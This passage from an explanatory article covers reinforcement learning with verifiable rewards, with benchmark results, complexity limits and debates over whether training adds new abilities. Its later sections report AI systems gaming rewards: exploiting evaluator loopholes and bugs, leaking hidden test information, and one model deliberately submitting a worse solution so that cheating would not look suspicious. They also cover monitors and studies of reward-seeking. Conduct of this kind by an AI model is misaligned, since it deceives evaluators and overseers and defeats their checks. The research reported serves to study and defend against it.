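The winner now has twice the weight of the five others combined. RiVER averages these rewards over the ten instances and uses the result directly as the advantage in GRPO. Because only ranks count, an instance with large numbers has no more influence than one with small numbers, but a narrow win counts as much as a wide one, as in self-labelling. If two programs tie for first place, neither gets the winner's reward of 1, so the extra credit disappears when the model keeps writing equally good programs.

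### Results on contest problems

Lin and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on 12 problems from the heuristic contests of AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. In these contests, people write programs for optimization problems whose best answers nobody knows. They tested the models on ALE-Bench, which consists of earlier AtCoder heuristic contests, and on three benchmarks of ordinary programming problems, where a program must produce exactly the right outputs. The ALE-Bench column gives a contest rating, and the other columns give the percentage of problems solved.

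| Model and training | ALE-Bench | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Average scores | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 56.7 | 49.1 | 39.7 |
| RiVER | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, untrained | 805 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Average scores | 886 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 931 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 31.9 |
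| RiVER | 962 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 34.3 |

("Untrained" here means before this additional training.)

Every kind of reward improved the contest ratings, and RiVER produced the highest ratings for both models. Qwen3-8B's rating of 987 would still put it behind about 77 per cent of the human contestants, down from 86 per cent before training. On the ordinary programming problems, RiVER raised the average score by 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for GLM-Z1-9B, although this training gave the models no correct answers.

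Lin and colleagues conclude that training on raw scores does not transfer to ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's results, which barely changed, support this, but GLM-Z1-9B trained on average scores gained 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 1.9 on average over the three benchmarks, more than half of RiVER's gain. The table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference is due to chance. For Qwen3-8B, the five alternatives to RiVER all scored between 39.6 and 41.2 on USACO, so RiVER's 43.3 looks like a real improvement. RiVER's 54.7 for GLM-Z1-9B on LiveCodeBench v5 is less convincing, because the alternatives scored between 50.1 and 53.5.

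With evenly spaced ranks, the contest ratings rose almost as much as with RiVER, but Qwen3-8B's other scores stayed about the same or fell. Giving a reward of 1 to the program with the best average score in the group and 0 to all others did not consistently help Qwen3-8B either. RiVER's advantage came from combining ranks on each instance with extra weight for the winner.

The programs show modest progress. One training problem is to join 300 moving points into ten groups of 30 with as little total connecting distance as possible, on a map whose opposite edges connect. Before training, Qwen3-8B's best program put the first 30 points on the list in one group, the next 30 in another and so on, regardless of where they were. After training with RiVER, the best program built each group by repeatedly adding the point nearest to any point already in it. Training on average scores led to a cruder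 version, which added the points nearest to the group's first point. Both trained programs joined all the points at the start, but a stronger solution might wait for points to move closer together.

### Whether the training improves general reasoning

Programs for optimization contests have much in common with other programs, so some transfer between them is not surprising. Li and colleagues claim more broadly in *Forge* that training on NP-hard problems improves reasoning in general. Their model's average score on five benchmarks of logic, mathematics, science questions and following instructions rose from 50.4 to 53.6, while the score of the model trained by imitation fell to 38.4.

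The largest gain was in following instructions, where the score rose from 73.5 to 79.6. Pass/fail rewards alone raised it to 78.3, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to find better answers. Practice in following a required format and a list of rules may be enough to explain it.

The gain on science questions, from 33.3 to 37.4, is even less certain. The benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, so 4.1 points is about eight questions. Scores also varied widely between similar runs. Two runs that differed only in whether the training instances were ordered from easy to hard scored 30.8 and 38.9.

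Training on mathematics problems with known answers worked about as well as training on NP-hard problems. It raised the same model's average to 53.9, and training on a mixture of the two raised it to 54.2. The advantage of NP-hard problems is that a program can generate and score as many new instances as anyone wants.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the variety of tasks drives generalization more than the amount of data. Their models averaged 53.0 when trained on three tasks, 52.9 on five, 53.1 on seven and 53.6 on all ten, while the best run trained only on the TSP averaged 52.9. These differences are too small to support the conclusion, because the GPQA score alone can move the average by more than a point between similar runs. The researchers suggest that the model learned to handle constraints, judge quality and refine its answers, but they did not measure these skills separately.

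In *NPG-Muse*, Wang and colleagues report gains in mathematics, code and logic after training language models on NP-hard graph problems. They first trained the models to imitate 9,000 worked solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and then trained them on rewards. The gains could come largely from copying how QwQ-32B reasons, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the rewards.

*RLVE* (2025) gives better evidence of transfer than the other papers because it tests whether any further training would have helped as much. The researchers took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already had extensive reward training, and trained it further on 400 kinds of automatically checkable problem. Its average on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three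 times as much computing. This result supports training on many kinds of checkable problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of NP-hard ones. The models in all these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models would benefit.

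## Why a cheap check does not make learning cheap

Training on rewards takes computation both to find answers worth reinforcing and to score them. An easy check reduces only the computation for scoring, which for a travelling salesman tour means adding up its distances. Finding an answer worth reinforcing may still take anywhere from a few samples to more than any computer could ever draw.

### Graded scores and pass/fail checks

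Tour length is a graded score. Any two tours of different lengths give a gradient, even if both are bad, so a network can start from random tours and improve. If the checker instead returned "pass" for the shortest tour and "fail" for all others, an untrained network would almost never pass on an instance with 20 cities, which has about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and its failures would all get the same score.

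Secret keys are an extreme case. A common version of the AES cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, each 128 bits long. Anyone who has a message and its encrypted version can test a key almost instantly by encrypting the message with it and comparing the results. But a key with a single wrong bit produces output that looks as wrong as a random key's. Finding the key by trial therefore takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, or 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion attempts a second. If the check also showed how many bits were right, we could find the key in at most 129 checks by starting with any key, flipping one bit at a time and keeping each flip that raised the count.

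Labels don't solve this problem, even when they are easy to generate. A program can pick a random AES key, encrypt a message with it and store the key as the label. The resulting examples are the kind an attacker faces, so the difficulty isn't caused by unrepresentative training data. Still, nobody knows how to train a network on them to recover new keys. AES has not been proven secure, but cryptographers have looked for a practical shortcut since the late 1990s without finding one.

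### When every attempt fails

Many pass/fail tasks are less extreme, because the model sometimes succeeds. If each reply passes with probability p, a group of G independent replies contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.001 and G = 16, that is 1.6 per cent. At that pass rate, the model writes about a thousand replies for each success. Each reply may be thousands of tokens long, and checking the replies takes little compute compared with generating them.

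The other 98.4 per cent of groups give no gradient under GRPO, because every reward equals the group's mean. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work out how the gradient depends on the share s of replies that pass. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, it is

√(s(1 − s)) × (average of ∇log p(t) over correct replies − average over wrong replies),

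where p(t) is the probability of reply t. The factor in front is 0.5 when half the replies pass, 0.24 when one in 16 does, and 0 when all or none do. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor would be s(1 − s), which is only 0.06 for one success in 16. The division strengthens the signal from a rare success, but it can't create one when there is no success.

When answers are long, p is often small. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9 and one mistake ruins the answer, it solves 12 per cent of problems with 20 steps, 0.5 per cent with 50 and 0.003 per cent with 100.

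### What hardness rules out

NP-hardness probably also limits what any trained network can do, however long the training lasts. Suppose that for every number of cities n, some network could solve every instance of the TSP with a target length, and that its size and running time grew no faster than a fixed power of n. Then, however hard these networks were to find, every problem in NP would belong to *P/poly*, the class of problems that such a series of networks can solve, one for each input size.

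In 1980 Karp and Richard Lipton showed that this would make the *polynomial hierarchy* collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "is there" and "for every". "Is there a tour of length at most L?" is on the first level, and "For every way of closing a tenth of the roads, is there still a tour of length at most L?" is on the second. If small networks could always find such tours, we could replace the second question with "Is there a small network that finds a tour of length at most L for every way of closing a tenth of the roads?" The two questions would have the same answer because we can check the network's tours. Swapping the order also shortens longer alternations, until only two levels are left. Most complexity theorists do not expect this collapse, but ruling it out would require proving more than P ≠ NP.

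Like the theorem about samplers, this result doesn't rule out success at a particular size or on typical instances. It also doesn't apply to a language model that reasons for exponentially many steps. But training can also fail on problems that are not NP-hard. Finding an AES key, for example, is hard even in typical cases, which NP-hardness alone does not guarantee.

### How close to the optimum a fast method can get

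A nearly shortest tour can be much easier to find than the shortest one if the distances obey the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov independently found a fast method for this case that always produces a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one.

The method connects all the cities using roads of the smallest possible total length. It then pairs up the cities where an odd number of these roads meet, again keeping the total length as small as possible, and adds a road for each pair. A route can now use every chosen road once, and skipping cities it has already visited turns it into a tour. The connecting roads have a total length no greater than the best tour's, because removing one road from that tour leaves all the cities connected. The added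 roads total at most half the best tour's length, because going round that tour gives two ways to make the pairs, and the shorter one is at most half the tour.

In the four-city example, the connecting roads are AB, BC and CD, with a total length of 9. A and D each have an odd number of these roads, so the method adds DA and finds the optimal tour, which has length 14. But it only guarantees a length of at most 21, which every tour in this example satisfies, since the longest is 20.

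Researchers have since lowered the factor of 3/2 by a tiny amount. Guaranteeing a factor below 123/122 (about 0.8 per cent above the optimum) is NP-hard. For points in the plane, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that fast methods can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, although the running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

If distances can be arbitrary, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any constant factor of the shortest unless P = NP. The proof uses Karp's problem of finding a loop through every town. We can convert a network of 20 towns into a TSP as before, keeping a distance of 1 where there is a road but using 1,000 instead of 2 where there is none. The best tour then has length 20 if the loop exists and at least 1,019 if not. A method that always came within a factor of 50 would return a tour of at most 1,000 whenever the loop existed,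 so it would solve Karp's problem. Larger distances rule out larger factors in the same way.

Length is a graded score in this example too, because it shows how many missing roads a tour uses. Training might reduce that number from five to one, but deciding whether any tour uses none is the original NP-hard problem. A graded score helps a model improve without guaranteeing that it will find the best answer. The training signal also weakens as the sampled tours become nearly equal in length.

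### Starting with easier problems

When a model rarely succeeds, one remedy is to train it on easier problems first. Suppose this raises its chance of getting each step right from 0.9 to 0.95. Its chance of solving a 50-step problem then rises from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent, and the chance that a group of 16 replies contains a success rises from 8 to 72 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can improve steps that the model can already practise, and so build solutions that were absent from the starting model.

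Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how the difficulty of training problems affects reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model from scratch on generated arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO on problems from different ranges. Training on 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the original range, raised *pass@128* on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. Pass@128 is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 replies is correct, and a reply counted only if both its steps and its answer were right. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far out of range. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but can solve if given many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

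An easier problem can also help without any training. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gave a model simpler subproblems for 98 mathematics problems it never solved. Each subproblem needed a skill used in the full solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its mean accuracy rose from 0 to 46.9 per cent. But someone needs to know what the solution requires to pick a useful subproblem.

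### Starting from a pretrained model

RLVR is feasible for language models only because they are pretrained on text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that chose tokens at random would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. After pretraining, the same answer may be likely enough to appear in a group of 16 attempts.

A little pretraining exposure to a new setting can be enough for GRPO to transfer a model's skills to it. In another experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, the model learned to solve problems in one setting, but its pretraining data included only the simplest problems from another. When these problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the data, GRPO did not transfer the model's skills. At 1 per cent it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

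But pretraining can also hold a model back. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. A network that started from random weights avoided the drop in pass@k seen in the pretrained one. However, starting from scratch is realistic for classifying digits, where a random guess is right a tenth of the time, but not for producing long written answers.

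### Adding labels where every attempt fails

If correct solutions are available, training can fall back on them. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy gradient when at least one reply to a problem earns a reward, and imitates a known solution when none does. Across 35 combinations of five training datasets and seven test datasets, the method beat ordinary reward training in 24, lost in 10 and tied in one.

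The method did worst after training on LIMO, a set of 817 especially hard problems, losing in five of seven tests. This is surprising because a fallback should help most where attempts usually fail. Liu and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small and too hard for imitation to help. On HiTab, a dataset of questions about tables, the method scored 18.5 per cent, against 30.0 for rewards alone and 38.6 for imitation followed by rewards. Switching between the two signals problem by problem can therefore be worse than using them one after the other.

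Cai, Fang and colleagues needed far fewer solutions in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 replies per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed 256 times, the trained model solved 226.

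Some of this gain may not be new reasoning. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, while DeepSeek reported about 86 per cent for the same model. A limit on reply length or a mismatch in answer format could explain the gap. If so, the training may have partly taught the models to finish within the length limit or to give answers in the format the checker accepted.

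### Keeping rare choices alive

Training can also make rare successes rarer. In a wrong reply, GRPO lowers the probability of every token, including those that began a promising line of reasoning. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that this stopped the model from using words such as "wait" and "however" where they had been unlikely. Rewarding the model for spreading its probability more evenly, to counter this, also encouraged irrelevant words, and performance collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

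Their own method is more selective. It protects a rare token in a below-average reply only if the token's probability is more than 2 per cent of the most likely token's at that point. With this method, a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 60.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points higher than with earlier methods.

Words like "Wait" help only in the right places. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into a base model's replies, and the model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent.

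Another approach is to train for pass@k directly. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). This concentrates training on problems that the model rarely solves. With k = 16, the multiplier is 15.8 for p = 0.001 but only 0.0005 for p = 0.5. This approach still can't help when no sampled reply succeeds, because there is no correct reply to reinforce.

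In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) get a training signal even from groups in which every reply is wrong. They give each wrong reply a reward of −1 and don't subtract the group's mean, so training makes the sampled mistakes less likely. This can help a model that has only a few plausible approaches to a problem, but it would help little with guessing a 128-bit secret key, since each wrong guess rules out only one of 2¹²⁸ candidates.

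### Whether RLVR finds answers the starting model could not

Since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them better at producing answers they could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

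Both results can hold because pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in a single attempt, while pass@256 measures the range of problems it can solve at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.10 and another with probability 0.02. Its average pass@1 is 6 per cent, and with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training changes the probabilities to 0.90 and 0, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while pass@256 falls to about 50 per cent.

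Later measurements show the same pattern. The table gives scores in per cent before and after training with GRPO.

| Model | Test | One attempt | 256 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 → 28.3 | 68.3 → 66.8 | Zhang, Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 64.5 → 77.5 | 96.2 → 93.0 | Chen and colleagues |
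| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 | Chen and colleagues |

Lucky guesses inflate scores when a model gets 256 attempts at each problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would solve 23 per cent of the problems. This could favour the starting models, whose answers vary more. But when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the starting models had solved, they found at least one valid solution to most of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests.

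Training can reduce the total number of problems a model solves and still add new ones. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made some problems solvable that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256 but still narrows the model's answers. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on harder benchmarks.

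Their full method, which gives most of the weight to such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks the score stayed within half a point of the starting model's, so the method's main effect was to keep scores from falling.

Counts of newly solved problems can overstate the effect of training, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If researchers select problems with no successes and test the same model again, some will appear newly solved without any training. Nguyen and colleagues compared two training sets using problems that the starting model had never solved. Training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on these problems, while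 training on the full dataset raised it much less. But the model trained on hard problems gradually forgot easier ones, so its overall pass@128 eventually fell.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that most of the gain from RLVR came from a small share of token choices. They had Qwen3-4B's starting model write each reply, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4 per cent of tokens. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent on its own. The combined model solved 67.5 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the starting model could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that RLVR created new abilities, but it suggests that accuracy can improve with less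 loss of variety than usual.

The controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue explain much of the disagreement. GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems like those in pretraining, and raised both on somewhat harder ones. Studies of standard mathematics benchmarks mostly test familiar kinds of problem, while those that report new abilities often use unfamiliar ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, trained models on artificial programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. Their success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly, which the paper interprets as the models discovering new procedures.

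Whether training lets a model do something new is partly a matter of degree. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the starting model can in principle write any answer, but it may need far too many attempts. If 256 attempts are enough and people have a checker when they use the model, they can sample that many replies from the starting model and keep one that passes, so training mainly saves them attempts. But if an answer would take the starting model a billion attempts, a model that learns to produce it within ten can solve a problem that sampling would not have solved in practice.

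## When the checker tests less than people want

Training on rewards makes a model better at passing the check, but a checker can test the stated problem correctly and still leave out something people care about.

Suppose that A in the four-city example is a depot, B, C and D are shops, and a van leaves A at 8:00 and takes half an hour per unit of distance. It reaches D at 12:30 on the route A–B–C–D–A and at 10:30 in the opposite direction. Both routes have length 14, so a reward based on length gives them both −14. If D accepts deliveries only until 11:00, only the second route works, but the reward is no higher for it. If the driver may work for only six hours, both routes are illegal because they take seven, but they still get the highest reward because no other route is shorter.

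One option is to penalize each broken rule, but the penalty must exceed the distance saved by breaking it. Leaving out D shortens the trip from 14 to 10, so with a penalty of 3 for a missed shop, the incomplete route scores −13 and beats the complete route's −14. Rejecting every illegal route avoids this. But if no legal route exists, the model can earn a reward only by exploiting a fault in the checker, unless it is also allowed to report that the task is impossible.

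The program ignores opening hours because its author didn't include them in the requirements. A checker can also have a bug that stops it from testing what its author intended. For example, a program meant to confirm that the van visits every shop might only count the stops. It would then accept the route A–B–C–B–A, which has as many stops as a complete route but skips a shop. If a language model is the judge, a confident explanation can also get a bad route approved, even if the judge's instructions are complete.

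*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses *reward misspecification* to mean an inaccurate statement of what people want, and *reward hacking* to mean the harm from optimizing it. Many researchers also use "reward hacking" for exploiting bugs and fooling judges.

Rare faults matter more in training than in ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a fault and scores higher than any answer that doesn't. Someone who inspects a hundred answers has a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Corsini and colleagues sampled 256 schedules for each of 30,000 instances. At a rate of one in 10,000, such answers would turn up in about 760 instances, and self-labelling would train the network on those answers.

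### Loopholes that optimization has found

In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported on testing 67 mathematical problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Some high-scoring answers exploited the difference between a mathematical condition and the evaluator's approximation of it. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, while the evaluator tests only certain points. If it tests only whole numbers, it will accept (x − 0.5)² − 0.2, which is positive at all of them but equals −0.2 at x = 0.5. The researchers had to inspect answers and make their evaluators stricter.

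Rewarding faster code has caused similar trouble. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote programs for graphics processors. Its evaluator timed programs whose output matched a reference. Some programs exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Outside programmers discovered this by rerunning the published code, and the company acknowledged the bug.

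Hiding the tests doesn't always prevent cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluator METR's pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had to write a working solution that hidden tests would score, and it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about those tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic in which a model got hold of the correct answers without permission. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so looking for scores that are too good would have missed the cheating.

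In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) had a problem with a learned judge while training a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They wanted well-founded findings, but one reward measured how concerning the results looked, and the other was a pass/fail reward for investigating models in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

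Rosu and Wang then had the judge compare two investigations of the same model. This comparison was harder to exploit. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models with nothing to find. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model can exploit a fault in the checker without representing the checker, because the habit earned rewards. But a model may also work out what its *grader*, the process that scores it, is likely to reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that follows their intentions. The delivery van example would distinguish them, because a model that follows the customer's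 intentions might respect D's opening hours even if it believed that the checker ignored them.

To measure the difference, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They took saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from different stages of one reward-training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, in about 300 attempts each.

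| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents describe two authorities with opposite preferences because a model might otherwise infer one authority's preferences from the other's. In preliminary tests with documents about only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

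The main experiments also used three choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the results changed little.

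Two results give good reason to think that the method measures something real. The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. Another version, trained to exploit tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

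The documents also had side effects. At the earlier o3 checkpoint, both sets made broken promises less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes only the part of this side effect that they share. The o3 results also come from a single run. In a first attempt to find the o3 effect elsewhere, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. That was a small course project on a different model, so it hardly counts against the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all reward training has the same effect.

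Reward-seeking could spread in training simply by going along with success. Suppose half of a model's replies begin by considering what the grader checks, and that these pass 60 per cent of the time while the others pass 40 per cent of the time. If training multiplies each reply's probability by its average reward and rescales the results to add up to 1, the share that considers the grader rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round and to 69 per cent in two. In general, under this rule,

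change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to earn more. In the example it is 0.05, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives the rise of 10 percentage points.

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to reward training. One of its experiments used GRPO on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on the quality of the action, and the researchers added traits that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Positively correlated traits became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

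Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. The aim is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can deal with the cause.

One such pressure may come from the variety of tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of when training favours reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. To see why that might be, suppose a run has 1,000 training steps. If they all use one kind of task, a trick for that task gets as much practice as a general habit such as reward-seeking. If the steps are split equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick for one kind gets 10 steps of practice, while a habit that helps on all of them still gets 1,000.

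In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is initially, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

But the argument applies equally to desirable habits, such as reading the instructions carefully, which also helps on every kind of task. Training favors reward-seeking only if it earns more than an honest attempt or is more common at the start. Faulty checkers let it earn more, so varied training seems riskier with poor checkers than with good ones. This is an inference from a toy model, and the o3 experiment did not vary the range of tasks.

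### What the defences cost and miss

Hidden test instances stop a model from preparing answers to particular tests. RiVER's ten hidden instances, for example, make it useless to write a program containing ten ready-made answers. This requires a supply of new instances and time to run them. A program that fails on 1 per cent of instances still has a 90 per cent chance of passing ten random tests, and it takes about 300 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. Hidden tests also can't reveal that a route ignores opening hours if none of them includes opening hours.

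Exact arithmetic removes loopholes caused by rounding. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ leaves the number unchanged. A checker may also tolerate small errors, and an optimizer can exploit this by making many of them. Whole numbers avoid both problems. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google DeepMind published whole-number coordinates, so anyone can compare the distances without rounding.

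Tour lengths are harder to compare exactly when the stops are points in the plane, because each length is a sum of square roots. A checker can compute a lower and an upper limit for each length. If the ranges for two tours don't overlap, the comparison is certain. If they do, the checker has to compute more digits, which takes more time. Even then, it checks only the length, not whether the tour fits closing times or the driver's working day.

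Independent re-checking means having other people write a second checker without seeing the first one. This takes about twice the work, though running the second checker only on the best answers saves time. If each checker misses 1 per cent of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will miss only one bad answer in 10,000. But two teams working from the same incomplete description will leave out the same requirement.

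The second checker is also most useful outside training. Once its verdict becomes part of the reward, training favours answers that get past both checkers. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automatic monitors, which read a model's attempts and flag loopholes. Penalizing the flagged attempts can teach the model to use loopholes that the monitor misses. The paper's alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of adjustable values, which are deleted after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent the model from using loopholes that the monitors hadn't detected, but the experiments covered only small models and simple monitors.

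Another defence is to limit how far training can change the model, as GRPO's penalty does. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, the best policy gives each reply t a probability proportional to

p₀(t) × e^(R(t)/β),

where p₀(t) is its probability under the reference model. Take a loophole that starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 1 more than every other reply. With β = 0.1, its final probability is about 2 per cent. With β = 0.05, it is 99.8 per cent. A small change in the limit can therefore decide whether the loophole takes over. The formula treats a brilliant honest answer in the same way, so a limit strict enough to suppress a rare loophole also suppresses a discovery that is equally rare and earns the same reward.

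### Checklists judged by a language model

For many tasks, no program can check what people want, so a language model has to do the checking. *Soft-SVeRL* tests a way to make this easier by turning each request into a list of yes/no questions. If someone asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a reply that meets two of the requirements gets a reward of 2/3.

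The researchers chose requests whose requirements a program could check, so they could measure the effect of the judge's mistakes. They trained Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using checklists written by DeepSeek R1. Another language model judged the responses against these checklists. Command R7B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 73.9 to 85.0 per cent. Training on the program's checks instead gave 88.9 per cent.

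Shorter runs separated errors in the checklist from errors in judging it.

| Checklist and judge | Smaller judge (20 billion parameters) | Larger judge (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist by the untrained Command R7B | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Checklist by DeepSeek R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| True list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The score was 87.2 per cent with the true requirements and a program as the judge. For the larger judge, replacing DeepSeek R1's checklist with the true one gained 2.6 points, and then replacing the judge with a program gained another 0.6. In this test, missing or badly stated requirements lowered the score more than wrong verdicts did. But training brought no improvement when the untrained Command R7B judged DeepSeek R1's checklists, so the judge still has to be good enough.

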